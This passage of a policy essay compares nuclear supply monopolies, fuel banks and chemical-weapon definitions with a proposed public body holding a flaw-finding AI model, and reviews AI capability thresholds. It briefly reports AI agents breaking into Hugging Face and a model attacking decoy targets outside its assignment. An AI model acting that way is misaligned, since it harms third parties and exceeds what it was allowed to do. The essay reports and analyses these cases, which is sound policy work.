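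Lippe-Ems also objected that Europe had milder ways to protect its supplies, such as building up emergency stocks or paying for exploration. The Commission answered that these were tasks for itself and the Council, which represents the member states, and that their existence did not make the Agency's action unlawful. The Commission may have been right about the division of powers, but its answer doesn't show that the milder measures would have failed. The dispute reached the Court of Justice, which ruled in *Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems v Commission* (1999), more than five years after the company submitted its contract. Under its current rules, the Agency can still object to any contract that might prejudice the treaty's objectives.

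Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave the Agency a much stronger reason to use that power. Dependence on Russian uranium has fallen since, but buyers seem to be responsible for much of the drop. Origo's *Változhat az orosz urán és az EU viszonya* (2026) reports that the Canadian uranium company Cameco attributed most of the shift to utilities' voluntary decisions, not EU bans. Cameco sells to these utilities and has an interest in presenting the change as well advanced. But the foreword to the Euratom Supply Agency's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) also credits "utilities and other market actors" with significant progress.

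Figures on the EU's reliance on Russia are mixed. Russia supplied 3,419 tonnes, or 23 per cent, of the EU's natural uranium in 2023, according to the think tank Bruegel. By 2025 this had fallen to 2,346 tonnes, or about 16 per cent, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*. Russia's share of enrichment fell only from 23.6 per cent in 2024 to 22.6 per cent in 2025, and the amount of enrichment that Europe bought from Russia rose by about 12 per cent, according to figures reported by S&P Global. The clearest progress has been with the Russian-designed reactors in several EU countries, whose operators all had contracts for fuel from non-Russian suppliers by the end of 2025.

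The Agency has less control over enrichment than over uranium itself. A utility that buys enriched uranium from Russia needs the Agency's signature, but one that sends its own uranium to Russia for enrichment and takes it back only has to notify the Agency. The Commission can stop such a deal if it thinks the work would be inefficient or unsafe, or would lose material, but Article 75 does not list dependence on a hostile supplier as a reason. In 1957 the founders exempted processing, including enrichment, and the Russian company Rosatom now has about 43 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity.

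Abnett and Crellin reported in *EU's uncertain stance on Russian nuclear fuel holds back investments* (Reuters, August 2026) that the Commission had still not proposed the phase-out of Russian nuclear fuel it announced in May 2025. Officials expected Slovakia, Hungary and France to oppose a ban. France had imported 39 per cent of its enriched uranium from Russia in 2025. The head of Urenco, a European enrichment company, said the uncertainty was holding back investment that would replace Russian supplies. An exclusive right to approve contracts is hard to use against a supplier when customers still need its fuel and their governments disagree about whether to stop buying it.

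### Could a public body own model weights in the same way?

Euratom is good evidence that one body can have exclusive title and exclusive control of contracts while many companies keep the material, but poor evidence that public ownership makes the material safer. Inspectors check both natural uranium, which the Community doesn't own, and enriched uranium, which it does. The Commission's heaviest penalty for breaking the safeguards rules, taking material away from the offender, also applies to both. The protection comes mainly from accounting and inspection, which would work much the same if the power companies owned their fuel outright.

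If the Vulnerability Office copied this arrangement, it would own the weights of a flaw-finding model, and a hundred security firms would each hold a copy. No firm could pass the weights on without the Office's signed approval. Inspectors would visit the firms, as Euratom's inspectors visit fuel plants.

Euratom's accounting would be the first part to fail if applied to model weights. At a fuel plant, an inspector can add the year's deliveries to the opening stock, subtract what the plant shipped or used, and compare the result with what is there. Measurement is imperfect, but the theft of a large enough quantity of uranium will show up as a discrepancy. Someone who steals weights by copying them leaves the original in place, so the records still balance. To be sure that nothing had been stolen, the inspector would have to know that no other copy existed anywhere. The Commission's heaviest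 penalty would also fail, because a firm that handed back its copy might have kept another.

Weights, unlike reactor fuel, also do not run out. A reactor's operator has to keep buying fuel, and the Agency can examine each purchase. A security firm with a copy of the weights could run the model for years without returning to the Office unless it wanted a newer version. One advantage of copying is that the Office would never have to ration weights among its customers, as the Agency must ration uranium in a shortage, though the chips needed to run the model could still be scarce.

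An unlimited right of use would be more dangerous for AI than it is for reactor fuel. Ordinary power-station fuel produces electricity when used in a reactor, and it has to be enriched much further before anyone can make a bomb from it. A firm could use the same copy of a flaw-finding model to search a hospital's software at the hospital's request and a bank's software without permission. The Office would therefore have to supervise what each firm did with the model as well as where the weights were.

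Reversing the Euratom arrangement would probably be safer. The Office would keep the only copy of the weights, and customers would send it programs to search. It could then refuse suspicious requests and keep a record of the rest. But customers would lose the independence that European power companies have. A company with fuel in its reactor can keep producing electricity for months during a dispute with the Agency, whereas the Office could cut off a hospital in an afternoon.

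Two other arrangements would keep more of Euratom's design. Security firms could hold encrypted weights that run only on registered machines, which inspectors could count. This would fail if anyone extracted the weights even once, because the Office could not control the unregistered copy. Or a public body could control AI chips, which are physical, like uranium, and can't be copied like a file. Scher and colleagues' plan for monitored facilities relies on this. But the chips that run a flaw-finding model also run translation and medical software, so a body that controlled them would control far more than one dangerous capability.

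## Nuclear fuel banks: guaranteed supply in place of national plants

Euratom's founders exempted enrichment from the Supply Agency's exclusive right to conclude contracts, yet enrichment is the step that worries people trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. An enrichment plant raises the proportion of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, from under 1 per cent in natural uranium to just under 5 per cent for typical reactor fuel. Harvey explains in *From Theory to Reality* that fairly small modifications let the same plant make bomb material.

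A *fuel bank* is a reserve of low-enriched uranium (LEU) for countries whose normal supply fails. A government that can count on buying fuel has less reason to build its own enrichment plant, and a weaker excuse for building one for another purpose.

### The 2005 expert report

In June 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, asked a group of experts how countries might share control of nuclear fuel production. Their 2005 IAEA report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (INFCIRC/640), describes three kinds of supply guarantee. In the first, enrichment companies could promise to supply any country that has agreed not to build its own plant and is then refused by its usual supplier. This would not spread know-how, but somebody would have to pay for idle capacity. In the second, a group of governments could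 make the same promise. In the third, the IAEA could make it, using either its own stock or agreements with supplier countries.

The experts expected the IAEA to attach significant conditions to guaranteed supply. A recipient would probably have to renounce enrichment and reprocessing (extracting plutonium from spent fuel), at least while its supply contract lasted. It would also have to accept the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

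The group also considered joint ownership of plants, which already had two working models. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands ran Urenco together, and a committee of governments oversaw its technology and staff. Eurodif enriched uranium only in France and sent the product to the countries that had helped pay for the plant, so the partners got fuel without learning how to make it.

Several later proposals resembled Eurodif. Russia opened an enrichment centre at Angarsk, in Siberia, and offered shares to countries that did not enrich uranium themselves. Shareholders get dividends and preferential service, but Russia always keeps a majority. Germany suggested in 2008 that a country cede land to the IAEA for an enrichment plant. A company or country that already owned the technology would run the plant without sharing the technology with the other partners. Britain proposed an "enrichment bond",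 under which supplier governments promise in advance to license exports once the IAEA certifies the buyer. The IAEA's board approved the bond in March 2011.

Austria's 2007 proposal came closest to a narrow-mandate monopoly. All civilian enrichment and reprocessing plants would eventually have operated through a single Nuclear Fuel Bank. Harvey thought the board was unlikely to accept this because it would not tolerate interference with the existing fuel market. The 2005 experts had also wanted supply guarantees to be "free of monopolies".

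### The bank in Kazakhstan

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, offered the IAEA $50 million for a fuel bank in 2006, using money from the investor Warren Buffett. The offer required IAEA members to contribute another $100 million and the board to approve the plan. The United States gave $49.5 million, the European Union about $32 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each, Norway $5 million and Kazakhstan $400,000, according to *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان*, a 2026 article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium* reports that the IAEA expected the money to last 20 years.

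The board approved the bank on 3 December 2010. Negotiations with the host, Kazakhstan, lasted until August 2015, and the storage building opened on 29 August 2017 at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan. The first uranium arrived in October 2019. According to the plant, operations began on 10 December that year.

The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in sixty cylinders, somewhat more than a typical power reactor needs for one full core. The IAEA owns the uranium, while Kazakhstan is responsible for safety and security. IAEA officials wanted uranium they could release without the supplier country's consent, so that no supplier could veto a delivery (Arms Control Today, 2015). They could not remove every such risk, because Kazakhstan is landlocked and the IAEA needed transit agreements with Russia and China.

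The IAEA lists five conditions for releasing fuel, and its director general decides whether a country meets them:

1. Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of LEU to a nuclear power plant.
2. The country cannot get LEU from the market, from another government or by any other means.
3. The IAEA's latest report on nuclear safeguards concludes that the country has not diverted any declared nuclear material.
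4. The board is not considering any problem with safeguards in that country.
5. The country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens all its peaceful nuclear activities to inspection and will cover the LEU.

The country must then sign a supply agreement and pay the full cost of restocking the bank. It may use the uranium only to fuel a power reactor, and not for any military purpose. It needs the IAEA's agreement to enrich the uranium further, reprocess it or pass it on.

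These terms are milder than the 2005 experts expected. A recipient does not have to renounce enrichment or accept the Additional Protocol. The bank also protects against only one kind of disruption, because the cylinders contain uranium hexafluoride, which no reactor can burn. A factory still has to convert it into fuel for the particular reactor, and if the only suitable factory refuses, the bank can't help.

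### The Russian and American reserves

| | Kazakhstan | Angarsk | American Assured Fuel Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | IAEA | Russia, until shipment | US Department of Energy |
| Available from | 2019 | December 2010 | August 2011 |
| Planned quantity of LEU | 90 tonnes | 120 tonnes | About 230 tonnes |
| Who approves a release | IAEA director general | IAEA director general | US energy secretary |
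| Price | Cost of restocking | Market price | Market price |

Russia pays for the Angarsk reserve, which is separate from the enrichment centre on the same site. The IAEA put the reserve's value at roughly $250 million. A customer pays in advance, and Russia sends the uranium to St Petersburg, where ownership passes to the IAEA and then immediately to the customer. The IAEA's director general decides who gets the fuel, but it still has to come from Russia, so a country that has quarrelled with Russia might not find the guarantee very reassuring.

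The American reserve began as 17.4 tonnes of surplus highly enriched uranium, which the Department of Energy diluted. In a notice in the Federal Register (2011), the department estimated that the reserve would refuel an average large reactor about six times. The department sells only to American companies or individuals, who can then supply foreign customers. A foreign user must have "good nonproliferation credentials", the seller needs an export licence, and the State Department must agree. In a later notice in the Federal Register (2013), the department asks applicants for facts showing that they cannot get low-enriched uranium in time elsewhere. It may also decide whose request comes first, whereas Euratom's rules require equal access. An American utility could reasonably rely on this reserve, but a foreign government that did so would depend on Washington instead of the market.

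### No fuel supplied so far

Nobody has asked the bank in Kazakhstan for fuel since it began operating, according to the host plant, quoted in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Supporting Statement for the Extension of Collection of Information* (2024) records a single application to the American reserve, which the applicant withdrew before the department acted. The department adds that a complete disruption of low-enriched uranium supply has never occurred. There seem to be no reports of fuel being released from Angarsk either.

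The IAEA meant its bank for rare emergencies, so disuse doesn't prove that it failed. A better test is whether any government gave up an enrichment plant because of a fuel bank. No such case is known, though one would be hard to recognise because governments seldom explain why they did not build something. The market was also working well before the banks existed, and a country that could buy from many suppliers hardly needed a bank as a reason not to build a plant. The 2005 experts mention a Finnish power station that, in only two years, bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies.

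Harvey warned in 2011 that the banks would not restrain a government that wanted enrichment for prestige, or to keep open the option of a bomb. Iran is the obvious example. The IAEA estimated that the country had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent in 2026, far above the level in power-station fuel. Kazakhstan has offered to store the stockpile, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Kazakhstan ready to store Iran's enriched uranium*, but Al Bayan reports that the fuel bank has no legal authority to take it.

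Kazakhstan is also planning a uranium reserve, for domestic use only, to supply its future power stations for a century. The reserve may include LEU, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan to create 100-year uranium reserve for future nuclear power plants* (2026). The plan does not involve enriching uranium, but it suggests that even the bank's host would rather not depend on the bank. The bank holds enough LEU for about one reactor core, which could help a country through an emergency but could not support a fleet of reactors for decades.

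### A treaty right or a favour

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and many governments in the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 mostly developing countries, think this includes enrichment. They objected that, under a fuel bank system, a country that had given up enrichment would depend on foreign officials to decide whether it deserved fuel, while the countries that already had plants kept them. In June 2009 developing countries on the IAEA's board said they would not support anything that endangered the treaty right, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Enthusiasm for Nuclear Fuel Bank Runs on Empty* (2009). That November eight countries, including Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, voted against the Angarsk reserve, as Horner reports in *IAEA Board Approves Russian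 Fuel Bank Plan*.

They had reason to be suspicious, because a provision of American law, reproduced by OpenJurist, requires the president to seek fuel guarantees that benefit only those non-nuclear-weapon states that build no new enrichment or reprocessing plants.

The supporters replied that participation was voluntary. Under the IAEA's plan for its own bank, access to the fuel "shall not require giving up the right" to develop a national fuel cycle. In December 2010, 28 countries voted for the bank, six abstained and none opposed it, as Horner recounts in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*. The new wording contributed to this result, but the United States had also lobbied hard, and some of the strongest opponents had left the board. India voted in favour although it could not qualify for the fuel, and said it would like to be a supplier.

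The reply meets the legal objection, but it also lets a country take fuel from the bank without giving up the option of building its own enrichment plant. Harvey defends this by arguing that generous terms let more countries rely on the market. That may be right, but the scheme then gives nobody exclusive control of enrichment.

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Actually, the NPT Doesn't Guarantee a Right to Make Nuclear Fuel* disputes the objectors' premise, noting that the treaty never mentions such a right. But the 2005 experts, reading the treaty and its negotiating history, thought that any member in good standing could choose its own fuel cycle. They also thought that a binding rule confining enrichment to multinational plants would change the treaty's underlying bargain. Non-nuclear-weapon states would probably accept such a rule only if it applied to every state and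 the nuclear powers had first taken further steps towards disarmament.

Access to even the voluntary bank depends partly on political favour. Under the fourth condition, a country can lose access while the board is still considering a complaint against it. Harvey replies that a majority of the board could throw out a baseless accusation. However, an unpopular country might not get that majority.

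### Sharing a product and keeping the process

A fuel bank supplies reactor fuel but leaves enrichment technology with those who already have it. This matters because a country with its own enrichment plant could make fuel for decades and later decide to make material for bombs. Reactor fuel still gives anyone who already has a plant a head start towards that material, so the supply agreement forbids enriching the fuel further.

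The Vulnerability Office could similarly keep the only copy of its model and give out software patches, or answers it had screened for dangerous detail. A hospital needs secure software but has no use for the model itself.

But patches reveal more than LEU does. An attacker can compare a program before and after the repair, work out what the flaw was, and use it against anyone who has not installed the patch, whereas examining LEU doesn't teach anyone how to build an enrichment plant. Screened answers are riskier still. If the Office tells a bank about an unrepaired flaw in a common program, a dishonest employee there could use it against every other user. Someone who collected enough answers could also train another model to imitate the Office's.

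Customers would also find it harder to check what they were getting. LEU from the American reserve has to meet a published industry standard, and a laboratory can test whether it does. If the Office told a hospital that it had found no flaws in the hospital's software, the hospital could not tell whether the software was sound, the search had been careless, or the Office was concealing a flaw for one of its member governments.

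The analogy fails most seriously on emergency supplies. The IAEA can store uranium years before anyone needs it, but nobody can stockpile patches for undiscovered flaws. The 2005 experts thought a credible guarantee needed back-up suppliers, but a back-up supplier for flaw-finding would need its own working model, which would make it a second holder. A neutral body could keep a sealed copy of the model for emergencies, but that would add a second copy to guard against theft, and the Office would lose its exclusive right once someone opened the sealed copy.

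The Office would also face some governments that want the flaw-finding process itself, because their intelligence agencies use software flaws to break into other countries' systems. Patches are no substitute, since they close the flaws the agencies want to use. A guarantee of free patches might satisfy countries that never planned to build a flaw-finding model. To make its right exclusive, the Office would need the others to renounce such models, and supporters of the fuel bank had to drop that kind of promise to get it approved.

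## How to define a dangerous capability

A narrow monopoly needs a written definition of what it covers. The Vulnerability Office's treaty would have to let a court decide whether a new model falls under the Office's exclusive right or belongs to the company that trained it. The drafters could list forbidden items, set a threshold for measured ability, limit the computing power used in training, forbid certain purposes, or restrict who may use a model. Governments have already faced the same choice over uranium and poison gas.

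### Dangerous and safe activities in 1946

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that only an international authority be allowed to carry out dangerous nuclear activities. The report, drafted by consultants including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the main problems of making a bomb, either as built or after a subtle alteration. Those problems were getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning it into a weapon. Hospitals and universities would have been able to use radioactive isotopes and run small research reactors under licence.

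The clause about subtle alterations greatly widened the definition by covering harmless plants that their owners could quickly refit. A similar clause for AI would cover any model that a little extra training could turn into a hacking tool, which might include most capable open-weight models.

Power stations were harder to classify as safe or dangerous because they need large amounts of fissile material. The consultants hoped that *denaturing* the fuel, which means mixing in another isotope that makes it unsuitable for bombs but still usable in reactors, would let them class some stations as safe. They thought reversing the process would take a large plant and a lot of time.

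The Acheson-Lilienthal Report claimed in 1946 that uranium and plutonium could be "denatured", or made unsuitable for bombs while still useful as reactor fuel. This was roughly right for uranium, because only an enrichment plant can remove the added uranium-238. But adding plutonium-240 to plutonium only makes a bomb harder to design, and in 1962 the United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium. The AI equivalent of denatured fuel would be a model that had lost one dangerous skill and was still useful for everything else. Experiments since 2025 have tried to make such a model, and have shown better results for removing skills in biology than in hacking.

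### Three quarters of the work by 4 per cent

Even for uranium, the boundary between fuel and bomb material is a matter of degree. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in *separative work units* (SWU), using a value function

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)),

where x is the fraction of the uranium that is uranium-235. The function is zero for an even mixture and rises as the material gets purer in either direction. The work done by a plant is the value of everything that comes out minus the value of what went in.

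Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of uranium at 90 per cent, which is suitable for weapons. It starts with natural uranium at 0.711 per cent and discards waste, called tails, at 0.3 per cent. It needs (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 218 kg of natural uranium and leaves 217 kg of tails. The values are V(0.9) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869, so the work is

1 × 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869 ≈ 193 SWU.

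Now suppose the plant stops at 4 per cent, a typical level for reactor fuel, and continues later. It needs 27 kg of the 4 per cent uranium to make the final kilogram, and producing that much takes 143 SWU. The remaining enrichment takes only about 50 SWU if the second step leaves its waste at the natural concentration and the plant reuses it as feed. The same calculation works for other stopping points.

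| Uranium-235 | Amount needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work already done | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 27 kg | 143 SWU | 74% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 177 SWU | 92% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 189 SWU | 98% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100% |

Most of the work of enriching uranium goes into removing the first 190 kg or so of unwanted material, and a country does that when it makes ordinary fuel. The usual legal line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium is 20 per cent, but the amount needed for a bomb falls gradually as enrichment rises, with no sudden change at that line.

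The 20 per cent line for uranium enrichment is somewhat arbitrary, but it works because two competent laboratories will get the same result from the same sample, and that result won't change until someone processes the uranium again. Being somewhat arbitrary is therefore only a minor objection to an AI threshold. The more serious worry is that two testers might disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

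### Poison gas: a list and a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a definition by purpose with a list of chemicals. Under its *general purpose criterion*, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas, and holds types and amounts consistent with that purpose. The list is divided into three schedules of chemicals and chemical families, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors look for. The strictest schedule includes sarin, and no state may hold a total of more than one tonne of the chemicals on it.

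Chlorine is on none of the schedules, because industry uses it in enormous quantities, but a cylinder of chlorine dropped on a town is a chemical weapon under the criterion. In 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury. The attack was illegal even though the member states did not agree to add Novichok agents to the schedules until more than a year and a half later.

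Inspectors can infer the purpose of a nerve agent from how much of it a laboratory holds. A laboratory with a few grams may be testing gas masks, whereas one with fifty tonnes is not. Quantity doesn't reveal the purpose of an AI model that finds software flaws, because a single copy can search a thousand programs, whether the user is their developer or a criminal.

### Items, computing, purposes and users

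A list of named models would be the easiest boundary to enforce. It would have sufficed in June 2026, when the US government required Anthropic to suspend access to a single model. But anyone who can download a model can train it a little further and release it under another name. A list could cover everything derived from a named model, much as the chemical schedules cover families of chemicals, but it would still miss a rival's independently developed model with the same skill until somebody added it. States took twenty months to add Novichok agents to those schedules, and AI companies release new models much faster.

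A limit on training compute lets regulators avoid listing specific dangerous capabilities. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations. *AI Act Documents*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes a statement in which the drafters of the accompanying safety code argued that the core of the Act's definition is whether a model matches or exceeds the most advanced ones. They expected only about 5 to 15 companies to qualify. A compute limit helps regulators find developers they should watch, but it does not measure what a model can do. The small model that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals would fall well below the limit, while a huge model trained only to forecast the weather would exceed it.

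President Biden's executive order of 2023 tried to correct for this by considering subject matter as well as computing power. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The lower threshold could cover a specialised biology model, but not a general chatbot trained on the same biological data among much else, with fewer than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

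A definition based on purpose would forbid attacks without restricting the tools. Trump's order of June 2026 includes a provision of this kind, which tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Such a rule is hard to apply to security researchers, who often write a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real, because an attacker would write the same code. Purpose is also an odd basis for exclusive control, since nobody should have an exclusive right to attack and everybody has a legitimate interest in defence. A rule about purposes would therefore make attacks a crime without giving anyone exclusive control of the capability.

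OpenAI restricts access based on who the user is. In November 2026, it released GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers only. This version of its leading model, GPT-6 Astra, is for finding flaws and writing exploits. Companies must prove their identity and submit their intended uses and security practices for review, according to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*. Individual researchers need an invitation and a physical security key, among other things. These checks will stop many criminals, but they won't stop a dishonest employee of an approved firm from misusing the model.

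They also don't prevent harm that a system causes without any user asking for it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face defended itself partly with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A list of trusted users would certainly have included OpenAI, but it might not have included Hugging Face.

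### A threshold set by the NSA

Definitions based on measured capabilities look more promising, because a model's capabilities are what make it dangerous. The American government adopted one in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June. The order calls for a classified process to test models for "advanced cyber capabilities" and for a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

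The order gives the agencies 60 days to decide what counts as a covered frontier model, but contains no definition or score itself. Developers may ask whether their model qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could leave gaps if developers do not take part or the agencies write the criteria too narrowly. The Next Web reports that the scheme does not yet cover open models.

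Keeping the test questions secret stops developers from training a model to do well or badly on them. But a secret test would be a poor basis for an exclusive right. A company that lost a model to the Vulnerability Office could not check the test, and a court would have trouble telling whether the Office had changed the threshold. The NSA also has a stake in the result, since it uses software flaws to break into foreign computers.

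The threshold covers only cyber skills. This keeps it narrow, but it would exclude a model that was mediocre at hacking and could help design a pathogen.

### What the companies count as dangerous

OpenAI's public thresholds are defined in words rather than numerical scores. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. The tracked fields are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, each with a High and a Critical level. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

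In biology, a model is at the High level if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. The fixed date stops the standard from slipping as better tools spread. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places a model at the Critical level if, given suitable tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without a human directing each stage.

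In early August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that Astra had. A model's capabilities are harder to measure than uranium enrichment, which a laboratory can usually determine without weeks of argument. Unlike an enrichment measurement, the result also depends on how hard the testers try, so a model can seem harmless because they gave it poor tools or too little time.

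*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published after an earlier revision, calls the High level for cyber vague and the Critical level extremely high. Its concern is that the High level requires a model to automate attacks, although a model could make human attackers much more effective before it automated anything. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version was on the way, so the wording may soon change again.

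Numerical thresholds would be easier to apply, but benchmark scores can change faster than anyone can work out what they mean. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a set of hacking puzzles in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Neither score measures how many hospitals a criminal could shut down with the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most other developers. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that testers should measure how much closer AI brings a particular kind of attacker to causing harm, given what that attacker could already do. That is the right thing to measure, but the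 result differs between a teenager and an intelligence agency, so one model would have several levels of danger.

Anthropic has thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research, and it revised both in the lead-up to its August 2026 *Risk Report*. The research threshold concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain.

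Those statements are compatible, because one is about a company's rate of progress and the other is about a model. A rate of progress makes sense as a warning sign. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But a rate of progress would not work as the subject of a monopoly, because a treaty can't transfer it to the monopoly's holder without transferring the laboratory.

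### DeepSeek's moving line

The Chinese company DeepSeek, known for its open-weight models, published its own policy on 3 December 2026. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports. In each field, DeepSeek compares a new model with the best models that already exist. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, gives the three tiers:

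- **L1** is below the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may release the weights.
- **L2** matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but is below the world's leading models. Release requires an analysis of the remaining risk, strict safeguards and the approval of an internal ethics committee.
- **L3** matches or exceeds the leading models. DeepSeek will not release the weights unless its analysis shows a documented margin of safety.

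刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek tests models intended for open release without the filters that protect its online service. This is sensible because those filters are not released with the weights.

Because the levels depend on a comparison with other models, a model's level can drop even though it can do as much damage as before. OpenAI's 2021 baseline avoids this problem. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test, the world's best model scores 90, and a DeepSeek model scores 70. The DeepSeek model is in L2. If a rival then releases the weights of a model that scores 75, the DeepSeek model drops to L1.

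The reason is that criminals could now download the stronger model, so DeepSeek's would give them little extra help. But if every developer reasons this way, freely available hacking skill can rise step by step without any single release seeming to matter. DeepSeek's policy partly addresses this by recording a model's cumulative contribution to risk. The analysis for L2 and L3 also compares the remaining risk with a fixed red line, but a model in L1 does not need that analysis.

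A treaty with a relative definition would give the Vulnerability Office the best flaw-finding models of the day, whether or not they were dangerous. It would also release older models to the public as soon as better ones appeared, even if hospitals still ran software older models could break.

### Skills that rise together

All these definitions assume that a dangerous skill is distinct enough to control separately from the rest of the model. Test scores give some reason to doubt this. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) looked for common patterns in the scores of dozens of public models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. One general factor accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation between models, and three factors for about 97 per cent. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues,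 2024) found that scores on a test of hazardous knowledge also closely tracked general ability.

The correlation between these skills is weaker evidence than it looks that they can't be separated. Developers of large models tend to train on much the same mixture of data, so the skills may rise together because nobody has tried to separate them.

Anthropic said in April 2026 that it had not explicitly trained Claude Mythos Preview to find and exploit software flaws. According to the company, the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. Anthropic is describing its own product, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data, but the claim is plausible because attacking and repairing software have much in common.

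OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Cyber also suggest that a general-purpose model can come close to a specialised one. Atom Heart Magazine reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 87.0 per cent on a test of finding flaws in browsers' JavaScript engines, against 85.4 per cent for the general-purpose Astra. Its lead was larger in writing exploits, where it scored 48.5 per cent against 42.4 on one test and solved all eleven scenarios in another, against Astra's eight. Astra did slightly better on a further set of 288 challenges, solving 96 to GPT-6 Cyber's 90. A treaty that gave the Vulnerability Office GPT-6 Cyber but left Astra with OpenAI would leave most of the dangerous skill outside the monopoly.

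It is easier to separate dangerous from harmless behaviour than to separate the underlying skills. OpenAI set up decoy targets outside the model's assignment. With no explicit safety instructions, the older GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a decoy in 49.5 per cent of cases. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07 per cent, even though it, unlike Sol, was built for hacking. DeepSeek's policy also distinguishes between what a model can do and what it is inclined to do. However, anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to restore the dangerous inclination.

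### Removing the knowledge before training

A more durable method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. They used a list of technical terms to flag suspect documents and a classifier to select which of those to remove. The models trained on filtered text scored much lower on questions about the dangerous topics and did no worse on unrelated tests.

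The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models that had learned the material and then had it suppressed. This is about as close as AI has come to an equivalent of denatured uranium. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information if it was given it in the prompt or allowed to search for it.

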